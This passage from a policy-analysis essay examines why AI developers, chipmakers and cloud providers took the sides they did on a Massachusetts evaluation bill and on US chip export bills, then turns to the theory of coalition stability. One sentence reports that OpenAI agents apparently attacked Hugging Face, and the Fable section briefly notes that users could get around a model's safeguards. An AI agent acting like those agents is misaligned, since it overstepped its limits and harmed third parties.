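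The provision could delay releases, as OpenAI claims, but only indirectly. It does not require an evaluation before a release, and its deadlines follow the calendar and the risk reports. A developer that releases six models a year would need no more evaluations than one that releases two, though each evaluation would have more to cover. Delays could still arise because engineers would have to answer evaluators' questions, or because a cautious company might hold back a model until it knew what a forthcoming public report would say about it.

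### What separates Anthropic from OpenAI and Google

All three companies exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, so the exemption for smaller firms can't explain why they disagree. Support for federal regulation does little to explain it either, because OpenAI told The Information that independent assessments should be a federal matter, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that frontier safety was best handled at the federal level. In Massachusetts, Finegold also called AI regulation a federal priority at an October event reported by Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. Governor Maura Healey had called for federal rules a few weeks earlier, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails 'Before It's Too Late'* (2026).

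Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what states should do while they wait for federal rules. Anthropic said in 2025 that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI argues that inconsistent state rules cause confusion without making anyone safer. Views about how urgent the danger is are policy core beliefs, so belief can explain the split even though the companies agree on the ideal level of government. But belief can't explain it alone, because each company's view of the urgency might depend on what the rules would cost.

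Costs are difficult to compare because no state has required such evaluations before and nobody knows their price. The fines are too small to matter much to companies of this size. The larger burdens would be staff time, the risk of exposing trade secrets, and public criticism from evaluators the company pays but does not control.

A company that already submitted to such scrutiny would have less to lose. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential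 information and request delays.

The agreements explain less about the companies' positions on the Massachusetts bill than they seem to, because both came after the companies had taken sides, although talks may have been under way earlier. Both companies now have outside assessors, so any cost difference due to the assessors has presumably narrowed. Anthropic's terms are somewhat closer to the Massachusetts provision, which would limit redactions and set a deadline for publication. But neither company's agreement would automatically satisfy the provision, because it would require coverage of every category of catastrophic risk.

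The computing threshold may matter more. The evaluations would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less. If so, most of Anthropic's recent models might fall outside the reviews it is campaigning for, which weakens the case that it is accepting a heavy burden out of conviction. Without the same figure for OpenAI and Google, it's impossible to say whether the threshold also gives Anthropic an advantage over them. However, Anthropic itself warned about this gap in 2025, and the attorney general would have to recommend updated definitions every year, so the company can't count on the gap lasting.

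Reputation is another possible commercial motive. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and a law that makes every developer publish outside evaluations would let customers check that claim against its competitors. Anthropic is also preparing to list its shares, as Reuters noted when it reported that the company had asked Congress to require independent safety tests. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' question about the timing. Investors might like a company with a record of passing such tests, but they would probably dislike a critical report every four months, so the listing gives Anthropic reasons both to welcome the evaluations and to be wary of them.

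OpenAI may have had its own reason to worry about public reports. According to PYMNTS, the debate took place amid growing concern about rogue AI agents, after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI may have expected evaluators to dwell on this embarrassing incident, but this is a guess, and the company has never given it as a reason.

### Applying the other tests

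The timing is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was hedging. It commissioned its poll before either chamber had voted. When it praised the stricter text, the House had passed a bill without any frontier AI rules and Healey had left such rules out of her own proposal, so the provision was far from certain to become law. A company that hedges also supports one bill to avoid a worse one, but the Massachusetts text was already the strictest on offer in any state. Anthropic could still have expected to gain outright from its early support, for instance through its reputation.

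Anthropic's record is fairly consistent. In 2025, before the Massachusetts bill existed, it objected to detailed technical mandates and asked for more disclosure about tests. The Massachusetts provision largely fits those positions, because it specifies what questions evaluators should answer without prescribing particular tests and gives the state no power to block a release. Anthropic's request to Congress for independent testing is also in line with them, although safety advocates complained that a draft federal bill it circulated in October was too weak.

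A sceptic could say of the same record that Anthropic has been enthusiastic about disclosure laws and much less enthusiastic about the one bill that could have led to a blocked model release or fines of tens of millions of dollars. Both descriptions are accurate. Telling which one better explains Anthropic's positions would require a bill that was flexible about testing but carried heavy penalties, and none of the five bills has both features.

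OpenAI says it wants uniform rules across states, but its record is less consistent. It endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which included an annual audit, when neither California nor New York required one. If inconsistency between states were its main concern, it should have objected to the Illinois bill as well. OpenAI may have hoped that Illinois would become the model for other states, which would make its position coherent. But that would still mean it accepted temporary differences between states for an annual audit and not for frequent evaluations. The burden of the evaluations therefore probably matters to OpenAI at least as much as the inconsistency does.

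Google's complaint about the Massachusetts bill closely resembles the one Chamber of Progress made about SB 315 in Illinois. The group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said SB 315 would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". This apparent consistency is little evidence of whether Google acted from belief or commercial interest. Both bills would have burdened Google, so a company guided by interest would have opposed both, and so would one that sincerely believed testing standards should come first.

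The clauses the companies asked to change are more informative. OpenAI wanted legislators to replace the evaluations with an audit of compliance, which would remove the provision's most demanding duty. Its concern about cybersecurity models gives this request a public purpose, but a narrower change could have addressed that concern, such as letting a developer postpone an evaluation while it released a defensive tool. Google's objection could serve the bill's purpose, since unreliable evaluations would not make anyone safer. Delaying the start until standards existed would resolve it. The amendment names only Senator Rush, which leaves open whether Anthropic helped draft it. This matters because a firm that helps write a rule may shape it around its own practices.

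On balance, the split over the Massachusetts bill is modestly stronger evidence of belief than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was, because Anthropic backed a demanding rule early and had no obvious worse alternative to avoid. Commercial interest could have led it to the same position if its models mostly fall below the computing threshold, or if a reputation for safety is worth more to it than the evaluations would cost. OpenAI's behaviour fits the commercial account somewhat better, since it supported the audit that added little to its duties and opposed the evaluations that added a lot. But a company that believed in oversight and doubted that such frequent evaluations were worth the trouble would probably have done the same.

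The safety group Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 and supported both SB 315 and the Massachusetts provision, and Anthropic took the same side each time. OpenAI also supported SB 315 in Illinois, but opposed the Massachusetts provision a few months later. Its shared position with the safety groups on SB 315 looks like an alliance of convenience, if it was an alliance at all. Anthropic's record could reflect a longer-lasting bond, but three bills over a year are limited evidence compared with the decade Sabatier had in mind.

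### The negotiations in Massachusetts

The two chambers passed different texts, and six legislators have been trying to agree on a single version since July 30. Finegold is one of the three senators in the group (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). July 31 used to be the practical deadline for such work, but new rules allow legislators to hold formal votes on negotiated bills later in the year (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Bills that are unfinished when the session ends on January 5, 2027, will expire.

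On December 3 the bill was still stalled. Aaron Michlewitz, the chief House negotiator, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic. If they finished the bill, Healey would still have to sign it.

Any compromise would test the companies' stated reasons. If the negotiators postponed the evaluations until the attorney general had published standards, they would remove Google's main public objection. If they kept the evaluations but exempted defensive cybersecurity tools, they would remove one of OpenAI's. If they lowered the computing threshold to cover more Claude models, Anthropic's continued support would be much stronger evidence of belief than anything the company has done so far.

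## Chipmakers and cloud providers

State frontier bills put most of their duties on developers, but developers need chips and data centres to train large models. Cloud computing alone is a $600 billion market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025).

Rules about who may buy advanced chips divide the firms that make and use them. A chipmaker gains when the government permits more buyers, while a cloud provider wants its own data centres to get scarce chips first. An AI developer gains if its rivals have fewer chips, provided its own supplier has enough.

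Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100,000 advanced chips a quarter and sells them for $30,000 each, while American buyers want 80,000 and Chinese buyers want 40,000 (all figures are invented). Without any rule, 20,000 orders go unfilled, and some of those may be from American cloud providers. If a rule gives American buyers priority, they get all 80,000 and Chinese buyers get the remaining 20,000. The chipmaker still sells every chip, but it can no longer make the two groups bid against each other. If sales to China are banned instead, it is left with $600 million of unsold chips. If output rose to 120,000, the cloud providers would gain nothing from priority because there would be enough chips for everyone, but the chipmaker would lose $1.2 billion in sales under a ban.

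### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed a priority rule of this kind, the GAIN AI Act. Companies seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China, would have had to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal. This would have followed a public notice period of at least 15 business days, according to ExecutiveGov. Exports could have gone ahead if no American buyer wanted the chips, but sellers would also have had to show that they were not offering foreign customers better prices, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

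Microsoft supported the bill publicly. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, and Anthropic also backed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Meta and Google took no position. Google designs its own AI chips, which might make priority access to Nvidia's chips less valuable to it, but Amazon also designs its own.

The cloud providers stood to gain priority in buying chips. According to investingLive (2025), they also favoured a clause that let "trusted entities" export chips without a licence, which would have made it easier to equip their data centres abroad. Microsoft and Amazon may also have believed that the United States should keep a lead in computing power. Because either commercial interest or this belief could have led them to support the bill, their support is weak evidence of which mattered more.

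Nvidia opposed the bill as needless interference in the market. AMD, its main American competitor in AI chips, would have faced the same requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that the rules would be impossible to comply with in practice and would stretch export controls far beyond their usual purpose, but its letter is weak evidence of what AMD itself wanted.

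Some of the opposition came from people who don't sell chips. Brookings, a think tank, published an argument that the certification rule could undermine American leadership in AI by damaging the world market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the bill to the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, a broad system of chip export limits that the Trump administration scrapped before companies had to comply. Because people outside the chip business also opposed GAIN, Nvidia's opposition doesn't prove that its stated reasons were a pretext.

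The Senate included GAIN in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. A similar proposal in the House never reached a floor vote. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had urged Republican senators to drop the measure. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* explains that the administration thought it would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Under one of those deals, the government took 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain Chinese sales. The administration therefore had a financial stake in those sales, as well as a policy of spreading American technology abroad.

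In early December, negotiators left GAIN out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Within days, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, then its second-most advanced chip, if the government received 25% of the proceeds, Reuters reported.

### Nvidia's case for selling to China

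Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that America benefits when China's many AI programmers use American chips, as Nellis reported for Reuters. The argument starts from the time and money it takes to switch to another maker's chips, since programmers write and tune AI software for particular chips. As long as Chinese developers rely on Nvidia, their work improves the software available for American chips, and their purchases help pay for the next generation of those chips.

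A ban would give those customers to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Huang says this could create a protected market where Huawei grows stronger, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales* (2026). Huawei might then sell better chips to the rest of the world. Huang has also said that offering China deliberately weakened chips only drives buyers away.

The last step has a precedent. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, points out in *How we win* (2026) that Huawei used low prices and state-backed finance to win much of the world's 5G market, and that customers then found switching to Western equipment too expensive.

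The argument that chip sales create dependence on American technology is weaker for China itself. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, made much the same case as Nvidia, but it also told Congress that China aimed to eliminate American technology from its own systems (ITI, 2025). If that's right, China may buy American chips only until it can replace them. Sales would then delay that replacement without creating lasting dependence, and Chinese developers could use the chips in the meantime. Dependence also gives the United States leverage only if it is sometimes willing to cut off supplies.

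How much a ban on selling chips to China would help Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei lacks customers, a ban would help by providing them. If it can already sell every advanced chip it can make, a ban would raise its prices and profits but could not quickly increase production. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours a hard line on China, says earlier controls on chipmaking equipment denied China the tools for leading-edge chips. ITI cited a report that China was trying to triple its output of AI chips. The case for selling is stronger if the equipment controls are failing, because Huawei could then make more chips to meet the demand created by a ban.

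Warren accuses Huang of spending years boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Nvidia has a large commercial interest in its argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### From priority to a ban

GAIN's supporters lost in 2025, but later bills were stricter. A day after the news that GAIN had been dropped, senators from both parties proposed halting licences for at least 30 months for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) reported that the halt would have covered AMD's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. In 2026 attention moved to four other bills.

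| Bill | What it would do | Among those in favour | Among those against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | Give American buyers first refusal | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic | Nvidia, Semiconductor Industry Association, ITI |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for a time and let Congress block other licences | Anthropic, FDD Action, Heritage Action | Nvidia, AMD, ITI |
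| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of exported AI chips | Anthropic, Heritage Action, six shipment-tracking firms | ITI |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Anthropic, Heritage Action | ITI |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud | FDD Action, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Oracle; ITI wanted it narrowed |

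The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. By July, the Senate's draft of the next defence bill included both bills and the MATCH Act.

ITI, a tech industry association, urged Congress to remove three provisions restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic, which supported all three, then quit the association, Curi (2026) reported on September 8 in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. ITI replied that its members, which include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, broadly agreed that the provisions would undermine American technology. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that both chipmakers were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the provisions. Nvidia and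 AMD compete for customers, but both would lose sales if the government banned exports to China.

The politics shifted in November, after reports about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia supplied. The American government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

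That same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). OVERWATCH would now block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips, and would cover Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill.

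In hindsight, GAIN looks like the milder bill that a chipmaker might have accepted as a hedge against a ban, since Nvidia could still have sold China whatever American buyers didn't want. But the White House was on Nvidia's side in 2025, so a ban must have seemed unlikely and Nvidia had little reason to hedge. Nvidia's victory turned out to be worth less than it seemed. By December 2026 the company had stopped selling H200s to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

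In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first". Banks reminded him at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill with that aim. Huang also said in 2025 that he supported putting American buyers first, while opposing GAIN, so his stated principle hasn't changed much. He may object only to writing it into licensing law. A critic can reasonably answer that endorsing the principle, unlike the licensing rule, costs Nvidia nothing.

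Nvidia's position changed more on tracking. ITI had warned in 2025 that compulsory tracking would let Chinese chipmakers advertise their products as "tracking-free". On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software if they were its customers. Huang said he had only recently come to see Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly. The announcement also came three days before his hearing, when a tracking law was close to passing, so Nvidia could have been trying to keep control over how tracking works. Either way, Nvidia evidently no longer thinks tracking would drive away too many customers.

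The makers of tracking technology have a simpler interest, since the Chip Security Act would create demand for their products. This makes them a good example of Yandle's bootleggers. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported for NBC News that six companies specialising in tracking sensitive shipments had endorsed the act and said it would make American chip companies more competitive.

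### A shared belief about China

Advocates of chip limits share a policy core belief, but it concerns China more than AI. They think Chinese access to the most advanced chips is a serious danger and that government, rather than the companies selling the chips, should decide where they go. Conservative groups, Anthropic and senators from both parties have all supported several measures on this basis, including some that do not give American chip buyers priority.

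Beyond export controls, Scott and Warren disagree about a good deal. At the December hearing, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott spoke of a race that America must win and praised innovators for improving life at home. Warren said that people with any view of AI regulation could agree on keeping AI from the Chinese military, but she also wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" at home. Two politicians who agree on export controls could easily oppose each other over a frontier AI bill.

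Whether this is an advocacy coalition or an alliance of convenience therefore depends on the policy field. Scott and Warren share the beliefs that matter for export controls, but across AI policy as a whole they share only one preferred rule.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI safety rules, uses arguments that suit this mixed coalition. Its 2025 letter supporting GAIN focused on how Nvidia's sales to China could hurt American firms that needed the same chips, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). In a letter about cloud access, ARI (2026) stressed Chinese military development. Neither argument depends on concern about a catastrophe caused by AI itself. ARI may hold these views sincerely, or it may have picked the arguments most likely to persuade senators. Pechmann and Hinkel's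 finding that groups speak more freely about motives other than their own would fit the second possibility.

Anthropic's record is consistent with belief. It supported GAIN, which offered American buyers priority, and then three bills that mainly restrict what China can get. It also left a trade association over these bills, when it could have stayed and disagreed. But all four measures would leave Anthropic's Chinese competitors with fewer chips. The measures differ much more in how they benefit cloud providers than in how they benefit Anthropic, so its consistent support is only modest evidence of conviction.

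Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify. The only measure they are known to have supported is GAIN, which was also the only one that promised them chips. Curi's account of the 2026 fight describes Anthropic as breaking with much of the industry and names no cloud provider among the bills' supporters. This suggests the two companies may have wanted a particular rule without sharing the hawks' view of China. But they may also have been reluctant to oppose Nvidia a second time because they buy so much from it.

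The evidence of coordination is also uneven. Semafor reported that American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote jointly to House leaders to demand the three bills. In June 2026, FDD Action organised a coalition letter asking for five measures, including OVERWATCH and limits on remote access. Joint letters like these require only a little planning.

By contrast, ARI sent its own letter on GAIN, Microsoft spoke publicly and Amazon spoke to Senate staff in private. Microsoft and Amazon each had their own reason to want the chips, and would probably have acted the same way without consulting anyone. Amazon may still have followed Microsoft's lead, which would be a weak form of coordination.

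### When limits reach the cloud

Cloud providers have more to lose from the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but don't clearly stop those companies from renting the same chips in a data centre abroad. Unlike GAIN, which would have restricted what Nvidia could sell, this bill could restrict what cloud providers sell by letting the Commerce Department regulate these rentals.

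Glueck argues that the Senate version would lock American providers out of 30–45% of the world market. He says it would prohibit services to Chinese-owned customers in Singapore while allowing the same services to the same customers in Shenzhen or Virginia. He accepts controls on China's military, its intelligence services and smuggling networks, but thinks broader limits would hand customers to Huawei. Like Nvidia, his company has revenue at stake and makes its case in terms of national strength.

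Supporters describe a much narrower law. ARI says it creates no new restrictions and only extends existing authority to cloud access. If so, the damage to Oracle would depend on rules the Commerce Department has yet to write, and a figure as large as 45% is a forecast of how officials would use that authority. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* even describes the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow.

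Oracle's opposition shows how one cloud provider reacts when a rule limits its own sales, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft and Amazon, which backed GAIN, apply a double standard. ITI's 2025 objections to the remote-access bill were also milder than Oracle's. ITI asked legislators to narrow the rules to specific concerns, such as computing power and malicious cyber activity, and welcomed some of the changes senators had already made.

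### The cluster duties in SB 1047

California had tried to regulate cloud providers in 2024, for a different purpose. SB 1047 would have covered operators of linked machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and suitable for training AI. At full speed, a cluster with that capacity would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, the bill's computing threshold for a model. Real training runs would take longer because clusters never reach their theoretical maximum speed.

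When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the capacity for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep access records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was running. Banks follow similar know-your-customer rules. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed them for cloud companies.

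For the largest providers, most of this was record-keeping that would cost little compared with their revenue. The shutdown duty was more sensitive, because customers might worry about a provider that had to be ready to cut them off. Google raised concerns about SB 1047, but its position can't be attributed to its cloud business, because it would also have had much heavier duties as a frontier developer. Any objection from Amazon or Microsoft would be equally hard to interpret, because they also build models.

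SB 53 omits SB 1047's cluster duties and regulates developers but not their cloud providers. It keeps the earlier bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. Dropping the duties removed one reason for cloud companies to fight the bill, but legislators dropped so much else at the same time that nobody can tell how much this concession mattered.

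### Investors and the developers they fund

If depending on a company for both money and computing capacity strongly shaped a developer's policy positions, the developer and that company would seldom take opposite sides. Anthropic is a good test because Amazon and Google both own stakes in it and rent it computing capacity. In November 2025, Nvidia announced that it would also invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips.

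| Investor in Anthropic | Issue | Investor's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | For | For |
| Amazon | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | For, in private | For |
| Amazon | Security of the Fable model, June 2026 | Raised concerns with the White House | Gave assurances that it was safe |
| Google | Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | Against | For |
| Nvidia | AI OVERWATCH Act, 2026 | Lobbied against | For |

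The June dispute was the most damaging to Anthropic. Two days after Anthropic released Fable to the public, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials first pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, then forced it to do so by imposing export controls. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

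An investor concerned only with the value of its stake in Anthropic would probably not have encouraged the US government's crackdown. However, a person familiar with the talks told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, and Amazon's Andy Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon may simply have thought the model was unsafe. It builds competing models, which could give it a commercial motive, but it also earns money when customers use Anthropic's.

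Cybersecurity leaders at Nvidia, Adobe and other firms asked the administration to lift the restrictions on Anthropic's security models because they were hampering defence against digital attacks, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026). Nvidia's planned investment in Anthropic might have given it a reason to help, but Adobe's participation suggests that the signatories mainly wanted to use the models.

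Nvidia's investment is also the best test of whether money changes a developer's position. Anthropic had backed GAIN before the companies announced the deal. Afterwards it endorsed stricter limits on Nvidia's sales and quit ITI in order to support them. In December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still said the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

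Anthropic could disagree with Nvidia, one of its investors, partly because it also trains models on chips designed by Amazon and Google. A developer that relied entirely on Nvidia might have been more cautious. The disagreement suggests that Nvidia's money didn't buy Anthropic's position. It is weaker evidence that belief determined that position, because Anthropic benefits financially from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

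## Why alliances based on interest last or break

Most of the AI alliances described so far are less than three years old, too new to show how well they will hold. Sabatier expected the line-up of allies and opponents to last a decade or so when policy core beliefs are in dispute, and allies to give up secondary aspects before anything in the policy core. Allies who share only an interest have no common policy core to protect, and some do part sooner, as this reasoning would suggest. Others have stayed on the same side for many years because they kept making money from a law.

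### Tests of stability

In *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, Collantes (2005) reviews two reasons to expect allies to stick together. An organisation that stays when it has little to gain can expect its partners to do the same for it later, and organisations with the same basic values tend to keep wanting the same things. But the political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that coalitions grow only large enough to win, which would mean that members join when a coalition needs them and leave when it no longer does. Studies of real coalitions have supported both views, sometimes in the same policy field.

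Jenkins-Smith, St. Clair and Woods (1991), in *Explaining Change in Policy Subsystems*, examined stability and defection in American offshore energy policy. They compared what organisations told congressional hearings over nearly two decades and grouped those with similar beliefs. Collantes lists the study among those that found stable coalitions. He also notes that the researchers chose the number of groups by inspecting tree diagrams, which leaves much to their judgement.

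*Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (Zafonte and Sabatier, 2004) examined alliances over car pollution, using coded testimony from organisations between 1963 and 1989. The study used a formula to compare how close each organisation was to its own group and to the nearest other group. Interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies mostly kept the same allies throughout, despite the 1973–74 oil embargo and the 1980 elections. The study found little support for the prediction that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones, known as secondary aspects.

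Neither study shows that belief caused the stability. A company that earned money from offshore drilling in 1970 probably still did in 1985, so its interests alone could have kept it on the same side. Zafonte and Sabatier separated fundamental from secondary matters, but they treated beliefs and interests together at both levels.

Collantes found less stability in a narrower dispute. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to make 2% of the new cars they sold in the state emission-free from 1998, rising to 10% in 2003. It reviewed the rule every two years and revised it several times. Collantes coded 175 testimonies from hearings in 1990, 1996, 2001 and 2003, and used software to sort them into four clusters by the beliefs they expressed.

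Only 15 organisations testified at three or more of these hearings, although each hearing drew 34 on average. Three of the 15, all environmental groups, stayed in the same cluster every time. General Motors was in a different cluster at each of its three hearings. The regulator's staff also moved a long way, and by 2003 they were in the cluster where carmakers had usually been.

Collantes's interviews suggest that testimony does not reliably show who is working together. Environmental groups coordinated through the ZEV Alliance, yet their testimony fell into different clusters because each group stressed what it knew best, such as health or engineering. The carmakers' testimony was much more similar, but Collantes found no evidence of significant coordination among them, and people in the industry told him that the companies competed too fiercely to coordinate. The older studies, which also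 relied on testimony, may have mistaken some organisations with parallel interests for allies.

Much of the turnover came from organisations entering or leaving the debate as their stakes changed. Four oil companies and associations testified in 1990 and none did in 2003, after the industry came to see the rule as less of a threat. Sabatier, who helped supervise the research, had expected more stability. The Swiss climate surveys also found that few early ties survived. AI alliances could be even less stable because AI policy is a young field.

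### When it pays to stay

An organisation that wants a law can leave the campaigning to others and still enjoy the result. The economist Mancur Olson called attention to this problem of free riding in 1965. Collantes infers that members need some private benefit as well as a common goal, such as influence over what the coalition asks for. A simple condition captures the choice. A member stays while

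*g* + *q* × *F* ≥ *L*

where *g* is its net gain from the alliance this year, *F* is what future cooperation would be worth to it if the alliance still has something to win, *q* is the probability of that, and *L* is what it would get by leaving. *F* counts only benefits that depend on staying, because a company that quits still benefits from a law that passes without it.

Suppose an energy company belongs to an alliance campaigning for a climate law. Dues and concessions to other members cost it $2 million more this year than it gets back. Future cooperation would be worth $20 million if the law can still pass, and lobbying on its own would be worth $5 million.

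| Situation (all figures invented) | *g* | *q* | *F* | Value of staying | *L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law has an even chance | −$2 million | 50% | $20 million | $8 million | $5 million | Stays |
| An election reduces the odds | −$2 million | 20% | $20 million | $2 million | $5 million | Leaves |
| Fuel prices change and the law becomes less profitable | −$2 million | 50% | $8 million | $2 million | $5 million | Leaves |
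| An election reduces the odds, but the company also believes in the law | −$2 million | 20% | $40 million | $6 million | $5 million | Stays |
| The believing company finds that its allies want a law it thinks is wrong | −$2 million | 50% | $0 | −$2 million | $5 million | Leaves |

In the second row, the company leaves as soon as the odds fall below 35%, even though its views haven't changed. That could happen on election night. A company that believes in the law, and therefore values success at $40 million, stays longer, but it too leaves once the odds fall below 17.5%.

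The last row describes how an alliance based on shared belief fails. Once the company learns that its allies disagree with it on the policy core, better odds of winning no longer hold the alliance together, because the company doesn't want those allies to win. An alliance based only on shared interest can survive such disagreement, which its members may have known about from the start.

One departure can also lead to others. If a large member leaves, the law becomes less likely to pass, which lowers *q* for the remaining members.

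A shock breaks an alliance based on interest only if it changes what members stand to gain from working together. The oil embargo and the 1980 elections hardly disturbed the coalitions in Zafonte and Sabatier's study, perhaps because carmakers still had to pay for pollution controls afterwards. Like the support condition for bills, the staying condition is easy to fit to any decision in hindsight. It is more useful as a prompt to check what changed shortly before a member left and whether members in the same position left too.

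### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition to resist mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), a history based on tax records, testimony, press reports and interviews, reports that the coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 in two years. On average, electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the members, and oil and gas about 15%. Dues in 1994 were between $2,500 and $10,000 per company, a trivial sum for an oil company, so saving money can't explain why any oil companies left.

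BP left the coalition in October 1996. In December 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. That same month, the coalition's own scientists told it that nearly all of climate contrarians' scientific arguments were false. The coalition kept insisting that the science was too uncertain to act on, and it joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the crucial IPCC chapter. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report in July 1996, three months before BP left. Brulle treats BP's exit as one of the first cracks caused by the coalition's stance. In a speech in May 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said that companies should consider climate policy before the science was conclusive.

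Shell belonged to the Global Climate Coalition through its American subsidiary. It said it left because the coalition rejected the emission targets that governments agreed in Kyoto in December 1997, while Shell's parent company supported them. In April 1998 Mark Moody-Stuart, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, called the differences "irreconcilable" and said the oil industry had to be part of the solution, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell withdraws from Global Climate Coalition* (1998). Shell's *Profits and Principles* (1998) gave the same explanation.

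Whether governments should impose binding cuts is a policy core question, so Shell's account is consistent with it leaving because it no longer shared the coalition's beliefs. The coalition had opposed mandatory cuts since 1989, and Shell had changed its position. Commercial interests could also explain the exit. *A Climate of Change?* (2019) argues that differences between national climate policies led some oil companies to plan for lower emissions. BP and Shell had their headquarters in Europe, where open resistance to climate policy may have harmed them more than it harmed an American company. Exxon had access to the same science and was still a leading member when Shell left. Shell had also revised its business principles after protests in 1995 over its conduct in Nigeria and its plans for the Brent Spar oil platform. It announced its exit while launching a report on its social and environmental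 record. Shell may have changed its mind, wanted a better reputation, or both.

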